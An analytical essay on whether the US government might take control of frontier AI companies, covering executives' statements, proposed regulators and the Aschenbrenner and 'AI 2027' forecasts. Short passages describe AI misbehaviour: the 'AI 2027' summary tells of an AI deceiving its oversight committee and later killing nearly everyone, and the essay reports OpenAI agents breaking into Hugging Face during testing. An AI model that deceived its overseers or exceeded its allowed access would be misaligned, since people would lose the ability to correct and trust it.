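At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, Amodei said that whoever came to dominate AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", which is the premise of most arguments for a national project. Nobody asked him about a government takeover, and the measures he called for were more modest, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China and to go on testing models for biological and nuclear dangers. He also wanted help against industrial spies, because some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million.

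These requests amount to the first degree of control plus some public services. He supported military use of AI with "the right guardrails", but admitted that Anthropic was still working out what those were. His only example, which hardly anyone would dispute, was that AI shouldn't be able to fire nuclear weapons without a human in the loop.

In the same talk, he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about four years. He didn't give a probability for anything governments might do.

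### January 2026: who might abuse powerful AI

*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, contains his fullest account of why he distrusts governments. In it, he ranked those who might use powerful AI, which he often describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

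Amodei considers the US government a greater danger than his own company, though he conceded that it was awkward for a chief executive to say where companies belong on a list of dangers. He argues that companies lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", and that much of what they would need to do to build a tyranny would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. He still thought they could brainwash their users, a warning that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length.

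Amodei worried that AI could remove a safeguard against repression in democracies. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, he argued, and some of them refuse. His main fear about autonomous weapons was "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thought oversight might have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

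This is a strong argument against one kind of takeover, a secret project under the president's sole command, though Amodei didn't present it as one. He imagined a single country's military owning the whole "country of geniuses", and thought other nations would then have about as much chance as mice in a war against humans. He also mentioned undemocratic governments expropriating data centres in their countries, but made no prediction about the US government doing the same. He wrote that the connection between AI companies and government was necessary "but must have limits and boundaries".

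Patel interviewed Amodei again on the Dwarkesh Podcast soon afterwards, and remarked that his own 2023 questions had aged poorly because they assumed that a decisive moment would come within two or three years. Amodei still expected one or more critical moments, or a critical window, when AI would give one country or coalition a large security advantage. He expected countries to negotiate over the world order at that point, whereas other people expect governments to seize the companies. He wanted democracies to have the stronger hand in the negotiation, but said the leading side shouldn't just announce that it was in charge. In the long run, he said, the world would need "some architecture of governance" that could control huge numbers of AI systems and still preserve freedom, but he described it no more precisely than he had in 2023.

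### June 2026: a power to block releases

For years Anthropic had mostly campaigned for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's newest models, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough.

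He said he had held back because early rules would probably have targeted the wrong risks. Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policies, where 95% of the compliance effort can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little. He became convinced that the risks were definite enough to regulate because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is remarkably good at finding security flaws.

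Amodei proposes modeling the new regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks.
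- If the assessment showed unacceptable risk in one of those areas, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".
- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report serious safety incidents.

Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and said it intended to back it with substantial money.

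This is the second degree of control, and it resembles the licensing that Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate three years earlier. It isn't a takeover, because the AI regulator would be like the FAA, which can keep an airliner on the ground but doesn't tell Boeing what to build next. The regulator could refuse a release only on the four grounds in the statute.

Such a power would probably grow. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model can't risk a refusal at the end, so it will ask officials beforehand what they would accept, and the officials' preferences will start to shape the training. Officials who can delay a release can also demand something unrelated in return for approval, such as looser terms for the military. Amodei evidently saw that danger, since he asked for protection against favoritism.

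The automated research risk poses a further problem because it arises inside the company. A developer could keep a blocked model off the market and still use it to build the next one. A regulator that took this risk seriously would want a say over internal use, which the draft SAFE AI Act would provide. That would bring the regulator much closer to controlling development.

Some investors feared government control of models long before Amodei's essay. In June, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt recalled that Trump-supporting venture capitalists used to insist that the Biden administration wanted to shut down powerful AI. He was amused that they cheered when Trump's officials did that to Anthropic. Their inconsistency doesn't make their original worry wrong. The June order had none of the safeguards that Amodei had just asked for, and Amodei could fairly say that this is why the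 power needs a statute. A critic could reply that officials who stretched export law would stretch a safety law too. I think the statute would still be an improvement, because a developer could hold officials to it in court.

Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and that "more aggressive regulatory measures" might then be necessary, though he didn't name any. The comparison hints at government control, because governments don't leave such materials to the market. But he didn't repeat his 2024 idea of handing over the most dangerous components, even though he now thought that AI was likely to become the dominant source of any nation's military power. Either he believed that the trigger he had described to Klein was still some way off, or he had become less keen on the idea.

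### Who decides how the government uses AI?

Just over three months before the essay, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. So he wants the government to have the power to keep Claude off the market, but he wouldn't let it decide how its military uses Claude.

Amodei's critics think he accepts state authority only when it suits him. If elected governments should have more power than companies, as Altman argued, then Anthropic's limits on the armed forces look a lot like the concentration of private power that Amodei had called undemocratic.

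Other critics think he concedes too little to the state. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs can't be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. He says Anthropic wants regulators to block a model only if it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and he mocks this as permission to harm the first 50. The mockery is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to be uneasy that Anthropic drafted the standard officials would use to judge it.

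Amodei's essay contains a reply to both groups. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on each. That would make his two positions consistent, since a regulator would check the company's decision to release a model, and something outside the military would check the military's decision to use it.

In February that outside check was a contract, but in June Amodei asked for laws to provide it instead. The laws would forbid using fully autonomous weapons against Americans and subject their use elsewhere to oversight through courts, legislation and senior commanders. A judge or a legal panel might hold an "off switch". The laws would also stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies for surveillance. Amodei accepted that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies,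 so in that respect the laws he wants are looser than the contract he defended.

He also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would rule out any takeover in which a national project kept the best models for itself.

I find this reply mostly convincing, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers when Anthropic refused, and it did. If Anthropic were the only company with a capable enough model, its refusal would amount to private control of defence policy, and Amodei's own principle would weigh against its refusal. The Pentagon's methods angered even Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. Klein introduced him as furious in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*.

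### September 2026 and the share offering

By September Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for alignment research (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). In 2023 he had told Patel that Anthropic would support government-enforced decisions to scale up more slowly. A government that set the pace would have more control over development than one that could only block releases.

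In the CBS interview, Amodei also returned to the worry he had described to Klein. In a remark posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), he said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that the government and the public needed "a stake". He went on to say that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation, which suggests that he did not mean shares. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes his view as a preference for joint governance over control by the government alone. That summary is more accurate than the headline, which could suggest that he wanted the state to take over.

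About six weeks later, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Klein's earlier point about investors now applied on a much larger scale. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) noted that the filing listed dangers as remote as human extinction, but might not mention that the government could seize the company. Amodei does not appear to have discussed that possibility in public since the offering. His silence is weak evidence of what he expects, because executives usually say as little as they can around a share sale.

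## What have the heads of other AI companies said?

Among the heads of the other frontier developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to asking for a public project to build AGI. He has talked for years about an international laboratory modelled on CERN. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want governments to do much less. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has warned of a political backlash without saying what form it would take. Alex Karp of Palantir, which doesn't train frontier models, gave the bluntest warning of nationalization.

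### Hassabis's CERN for AI

In late 2023 Hassabis said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He wanted international oversight modelled on both CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. The IPCC summarises research for governments but can't compel anyone to act. CERN does research itself, and its member states pay for the laboratory and jointly decide what it builds.

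By January 2026 Hassabis described a more specific role for such a laboratory. While discussing a possible pause in AI development, he said he sometimes talked about setting up an international equivalent of CERN for AI, and he wanted a "rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI" (remarks reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2026). He thought a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

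Hassabis would like the laboratory to exist, but he says it needs more cooperation than countries currently have, which implies that he doesn't expect it soon. Altman's view of a government project is similar, though he blamed the incompetence of the US government rather than relations between countries. The blog also includes the objection that supporting a pause on these terms is "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects the other players to agree. The objection is fair, since Google can keep racing for as long as diplomacy fails.

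Whether a CERN for AI would be a takeover depends on what companies would still be allowed to do, which these remarks leave open. CERN has no commercial rivals because there is no market for its results, but an AGI laboratory would have several. If the companies kept training their own models, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and it might struggle to match their budgets. If they had to hand over the "final steps", many states would jointly control the most important part of the work, which would be a takeover at the fifth degree.

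### A standards body instead

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan that would affect Google much sooner. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that companies and countries were in an intense race to build it. His new model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He didn't mention CERN or any state-run project.

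The new body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and would test those models for dangers such as deception and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. At first, developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

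The proposal starts with disclosure and later adds a power to block releases, so it moves from the first degree of control to the second. It is less clear how much of this control the government would have. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the body, as it oversees FINRA. A federal agency would therefore oversee the decisions, but an organisation funded by the developers would make most of them.

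Hassabis mentions the body's most far-reaching power only briefly. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". If it could order a slowdown, it would control development as well as release. But "coordinating" might only mean hosting an agreement that the companies were free to leave, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

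In January he said that a pause would require worldwide agreement. In July he proposed that the United States begin testing alone, and hoped that other countries would then agree on shared standards. Most likely, he still wanted international control but settled for a first step that looked achievable. He may also have thought that testing, unlike a pause, could start without worldwide agreement.

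Altman, Nadella and Musk all praised Hassabis's plan, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", Axios reported. They probably liked it partly because it would require very little of their companies at the start. Axios also compared it with Amodei's proposed regulator, which could block releases from the first day, and with Altman's suggestion of an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Critics fear that rules of this kind would entrench the biggest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply.

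Three weeks later he stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that he is using the change to press for independent oversight and has discussed it with the leaders of other laboratories. He may now have more time to press for oversight, but his views are a weaker guide to what Google will do, because Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive.

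### Musk's review by rivals

Within a week of Hassabis's proposal, Musk suggested a much smaller role for the state. He wanted the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company failed to deal with a problem a competitor had flagged. His reason was that someone in government without deep technical understanding would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model should be released (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Musk wanted the system to start immediately.

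Musk prefers the first degree of control, with the second held in reserve. But the reserve power would require officials to decide who is right when one company says a flaw is dangerous and another says it is trivial, and Musk thinks officials are bad at that. Something like this had already happened in June, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic after a report from Amazon, a competitor. Musk's system would give rivals more chances to trigger government action, and they would have a commercial reason to do so.

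Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Musk's company, xAI, isn't a member. Even the members don't show each other unreleased models. Musk recorded the interview on 20 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the interview doesn't show whether that incident changed his mind.

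### Zuckerberg against centralization

Zuckerberg objects to a single AGI project on principle, whoever runs it. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 10 August 2026) argues that superintelligence should be spread as widely as possible. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

He thinks that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would work better than they do today if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. He also argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however carefully its makers designed it. By this argument, even a democratic government's national project would be dangerous. The essay has a section on preventing "government tyranny"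 but no forecast that the US government will try to take control.

Zuckerberg proposes that developers share "intermediate training checkpoints" (saved copies of a model still in training) with the government and lend it technical staff, so that officials can secure critical systems before the model is released. In exchange, he wants no fixed review period. He warns that a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead.

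This is the first degree of control, because officials would get no veto. It would still bring them closer to development than Hassabis's 30-day review, since officials who see a model halfway through training can ask for changes then. Zuckerberg also says the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, which is hard to reconcile with giving everybody the same power.

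His argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. He concedes that such a system, running on a fraction of the world's computing power, could become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined. The simplest solution he describes is for several laboratories to reach this point at about the same time. He also wants the companies to build enough computing capacity that most of it can go on serving people's own goals. Neither outcome is guaranteed, and if one company got far ahead, it would hold the concentrated power he fears. By his own reasoning, a government would then have grounds to step in.

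Meta also plans to release the weights of some of its models. A government could take over the company's next training run, but it couldn't take back released models that people had already downloaded.

### Microsoft

Nadella's warning is about economics. In June 2026 he said on the podcast Hard Fork that an economy driven by AI "can't be about three firms", and that it was "not going to end well" unless AI raised growth across the whole economy (*Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy*, 2026). Two days later he wrote on his blog that if a few models captured all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". In *Microsoft's CEO Just Warned the Entire AI Industry*, South (2026) treats this as an argument about antitrust.

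Nadella's warning is conditional, and although the condition is fairly clear, the consequence is not. A political system that refused to tolerate a few dominant companies could tax them, break them up, regulate their prices or nationalize them. Only nationalization would be a takeover, so the warning isn't enough to count Nadella among the executives who expect one.

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an international body for AI like the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Suleyman was then at a start-up, Inflection. The new body would advise governments about AI without giving them any power over the companies.

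### Karp's warning

In early March 2026, days after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, Karp spoke at a conference that the venture capital firm a16z held in Washington. His company, Palantir, sells software that helps armed forces and intelligence agencies analyse data. Palantir builds other companies' models, including Claude, into that software, so a ban on Anthropic threatened its product directly. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, gives the fullest account of what he said.

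Karp said that if Silicon Valley believes it is "going to take away everyone's white-collar job" and also intends to "screw the military", this will lead to "nationalization of our technology". He used a slur to call anyone who didn't think so stupid.

Karp's reasoning was about political coalitions. He said the workers at risk are mostly educated people from elite or nearly elite universities who lean towards the Democrats. An industry that threatens their jobs loses support on the left. If it also refuses to serve the armed forces, it presumably loses support on the right. Karp feared a "horseshoe effect", in which the two ends of politics converge until "there's only one thing people agree on", which is that the industry should be nationalized. In Gioino's reading, Karp also thought the government would not let companies gather so much power and then dictate terms of use to the state.

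Karp's warning is conditional, gives no date or probability, and was meant to change his listeners' behaviour. Headlines made it sound more like a forecast or a general fear. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* and Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* both leave his conditions out of the headline, though they quote them in the text.

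Musk replied "Good point" on social media. The reply is too short to show whether he agreed that nationalization was a real danger or only that his competitors were behaving foolishly towards the military. His July proposal is a better guide to what he wants, and it would keep the government in the background.

### Have Karp's conditions held?

The first condition has been met if it concerns what the industry says. Zuckerberg complained in August that many AI developers were full of doom, and wondered why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. Gioino mentions a Citrini Research essay, on the prospect of mass white-collar unemployment, that alarmed investors enough to move markets. But the mass unemployment hasn't happened. Karp's mechanism depends on voters being angry, and a prediction of job losses probably angers fewer people than the losses would. In other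 interviews he has based the argument on jobs alone, which would make this condition even more important.

The second has held for one company. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued. OpenAI signed an agreement, and in April Google made a deal that lets the military use its technology. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Earlier, 856 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI had signed a letter urging their employers to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, Slashdot reports.

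Karp's conditions have been only partly met, so the absence of nationalization doesn't refute him. Anthropic's case is some evidence against his mechanism, because when the company refused, the government shut it out and bought from its competitors. A refusal by every leading developer at once would test the argument properly. When officials interfered with Anthropic's models in June, they cited cybersecurity, a concern Karp hadn't attributed to either side of his horseshoe.

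Karp seems to have been more accurate about the politics. By early June, Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was proposing that the government take equity in AI companies, and President Trump was considering public stakes too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Within three months of Karp's talk, the two ends of politics had moved closer together, but on government shareholding. Trump presented it as a way for Americans to get rich from AI and did not suggest punishing companies that refuse the military.

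Some writers now call for nationalization outright. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the state should take over the two companies if investors abandon them, so that their models could serve democratic values instead of profits. Karp, by contrast, imagined an industry that had become too powerful for voters to accept.

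### Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese companies

Ilya Sutskever was one of the three OpenAI founders who signed the 2023 statement that listed a joint government project as an option. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which the statement doesn't commit to anything. The company began with a plan to release no product before superintelligence. If it kept to that plan, a government that could only block releases would have nothing to block until the company was ready to release superintelligence. This comparison doesn't cover Sutskever's later remarks about government, or Suleyman's since he joined Microsoft.

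Silence from the heads of Chinese AI companies would be weak evidence about what they expect, because criticising state direction in China can badly damage a company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the share offering of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in the world at the time. An executive who remembers that has good reason to say nothing about a government takeover, whether or not he expects one. Praise for state direction would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

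The question also means something different in China, where the state could take over the final decisions about a company's models without any public event for its chief executive to predict. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment before launch, which is already the second degree of control. The Communist Party can also steer a private company informally, without a new law or a purchase of shares.

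## When did researchers and former staff expect a takeover?

Executives have almost never put a date on a government takeover, but two former OpenAI researchers have. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which the government joins the management of the leading developer in October 2027. Neither date has passed, but both works also made predictions about 2026.

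### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. He argued that rapid progress and poor security would alarm the US government, which would respond by starting its own project.

He began with capabilities, calling it "strikingly plausible" in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly as much again. Developers were also making models more useful, for instance by giving them tools and letting them work as agents. He expected "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 100,000-fold in four years, and thought this would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to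 GPT-4.

The two trends alone would give a 10,000-fold increase. The larger figure requires either faster progress in algorithms or a training cluster that costs over $100 billion, which he thought plausible but less certain. He also acknowledged that developers were running out of internet text to train on. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

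Aschenbrenner expected security to fail next. A thief who copied a model's weights would get what the developer had spent billions to make, but in the short run he worried more about algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas behind the next models, because thousands of employees knew them and could pass them on in conversation. He thought stealing them would help China as much as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, he predicted that within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, American developers would "leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

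He argued that companies would need the state's help with security. According to an expert he consulted, China could probably still steal a model's weights after a private crash programme if it made the theft its top priority, and getting the probability below 10% would take more or less a government project. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres. This is a plausible argument for government help, but one unnamed expert's estimate is weak evidence for such a precise claim.

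"Somewhere around 26/27 or so," Aschenbrenner wrote, "the mood in Washington will become somber." He expected a frightening demonstration to contribute, such as an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies might contribute too. Officials would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He compared this shift to the coronavirus pandemic. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars.

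His dates for the project itself vary slightly. He opened the chapter with "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", but later wrote that it would be under way "by late 26/27/28". No project has started, although the earliest of these dates has arrived. The latest is the end of 2028.

He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location and Congress to pay for enormous amounts of computing power. The leading companies would merge their efforts "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He didn't think this had to be "literal nationalization". The companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. But he expected the government to be "at the helm", so his forecast counts as a takeover even if the researchers stay on private payrolls.

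Aschenbrenner insisted that he was mainly predicting a government project, not advocating one, but most of the chapter argues that the government *ought* to step in. He thought a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI was improving itself. These arguments support his forecast only if officials come to accept them in time. His evidence that they would was mainly the pandemic and the Second World War, when the government did eventually act. He didn't examine emergencies in which it failed to act.

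Even the history he cites suggests a later date than he forecasts. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. With the same delay, a government that recognized the importance of AGI in late 2026 would start a full-scale effort around early 2029. One precedent can't settle the timing, though, and his forecast allows for a slow and clumsy start.

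Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024). That gives him a financial interest in the subject, although it is weak evidence about whether he is right.

### What the government does in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, also used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors invented an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real developers. In their scenario, the government gains control gradually.

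- **Mid-2026:** China's leader begins to nationalize AI research. Over the following year the country's best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent.
- **Late 2026:** The US Department of Defense quietly contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research.
- **February 2027:** OpenBrain shows officials a model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but cabinet officials think it premature, and industry advisers tell the president it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". China then steals the model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.
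- **May 2027:** Everyone working on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety.
- **August 2027:** The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also draws up a plan to use the DPA to take rival companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain.
- **October 2027:** A leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee to manage the company jointly with its executives. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.
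- **November 2027, in one of two endings:** The president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

Nothing in the scenario before October amounts to a takeover, not even the wiretaps, because OpenBrain still decides what to train. The committee is a borderline case. Its members vote six to four on whether to keep using the suspect AI, so the company's executives no longer decide alone. But Kokotajlo and colleagues put only "several government employees" alongside the company's leaders, so it is unclear who would win if the two sides disagreed. Kokotajlo later described the committee to Lawfare as a mixture of chief executives and government, "the president in particular".

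In the November ending, a state order closes five AGI projects, and a new structure overseen by the president divides power between officials and executives. The authors call this takeover "soft nationalization".

This ending depends on the consent of the trailing companies' leaders, who accept token payments for their computing power, don't sue, and get positions in the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that merging the projects against the chief executives' wishes would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Consent looks harder to get after Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026, since an executive about to lose an entire AGI project would have even more reason to sue than Anthropic had.

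A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reads the scenario as "a variation of an OpenAI business plan", because the government closes the leading company's competitors and lets it absorb their staff and hardware. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and calls for caution, so he probably didn't mean to help the company. But the critic does identify a real political obstacle, since five of the six companies would lose their independence and would have lobbyists and investors who could oppose the plan.

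In the other ending, the committee votes to keep going and the AI deceives it. By 2028 officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations, though it still needs their permission for major decisions. By 2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone, the government has taken formal authority over AGI but doesn't control the AI.

AI 2027 dates events to specific months, but those dates are less certain than they look. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the scenario as their best guess and aimed for predictive accuracy, but they expected to get some things wrong and warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. They weren't confident even about the type of Pentagon contract. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. A scenario with this many details will almost certainly get some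 of them wrong even if its general direction is right.

### Researchers who oppose a takeover or doubt it will happen

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) agreed with Aschenbrenner that governments wouldn't leave the companies alone, but they thought a US national project would be a disaster. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI. They had seen no credible account of how light regulation could last, since they expected governments to get more involved as AI became important to armies and economies. They didn't say when they expected this to happen.

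Barnett and Scher compared a national project with continued light regulation on four risks. They thought a project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. Aschenbrenner thinks the government is needed to win the race safely, whereas Barnett and Scher think the danger comes from racing, whoever runs the race.

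They would prefer governments to build the ability to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and then stop it. This would also be a takeover, but one meant to prevent AGI. So someone can oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI and still want governments to have far more power over AI companies than they do today.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines what would happen if the US government put AGI development under its direct control, and identifies seven safety features that could make such a project less dangerous. This is contingency planning, which she could do without thinking such a project likely.

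Others doubt that a takeover is coming at all. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, but that electricity's invention and spread were mostly private. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. In most cases the government remained a customer, often not the largest, because nationalization is expensive and the government didn't need to own a technology to keep its military advantage.

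Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would be closer to a nuclear weapon, which no private company may own. But some of his own examples fit the customer model, such as Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to make airliners. The disagreement is partly about whether the state can always buy what it needs, as the Pentagon could when Anthropic refused its terms.

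Some warnings of a "takeover" concern AIs rather than governments. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Governments might have to enforce a pause, but his timeline isn't a forecast that they will.

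### How the predictions compare with events

Security at AI companies has turned out to be about as weak as Aschenbrenner feared. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a month later the FBI arrested a Saudi national accused of spying at the company. Neither case shows that secrets reached China by June 2026, but a successful theft might never become public, so an outsider can't fairly mark the prediction as wrong.

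The evidence on Washington's attitude to AI is mixed. By the autumn, the leaders of all the major AI companies were asking for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded in September that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is close to Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion about what the government should do. The public was more worried. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

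The White House created the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting in October. But Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. Commissioning a report falls short of running an AGI project, though Aschenbrenner would point out that the Manhattan Project also began with a committee that achieved little.

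The table compares the main predictions with what the public knew in early December 2026.

| Source | Prediction | Date given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Models can do an AI researcher's work | By 2027 | Anthropic said in September that AI led over a quarter of its research and development | Not yet due |
| Situational Awareness | US developers leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By June 2026 | No public confirmation, but hackers later reached OpenAI's secrets | Unknown |
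| Situational Awareness | AI gives a frightening demonstration of its power | Around the time Washington's mood changes | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing | Partly met |
| Situational Awareness | The mood in Washington turns sombre | Around 2026 or 2027 | Members of Congress proposed strong bills, but Trump dismissed the alarm | Partly met |
| Situational Awareness | A government-led AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No project; the companies made voluntary commitments | Not yet due |
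| Kokotajlo and colleagues | China begins to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of a merger into one national effort | Missed, on public evidence |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading developer | Late 2026 | It already had contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of February | Met early |
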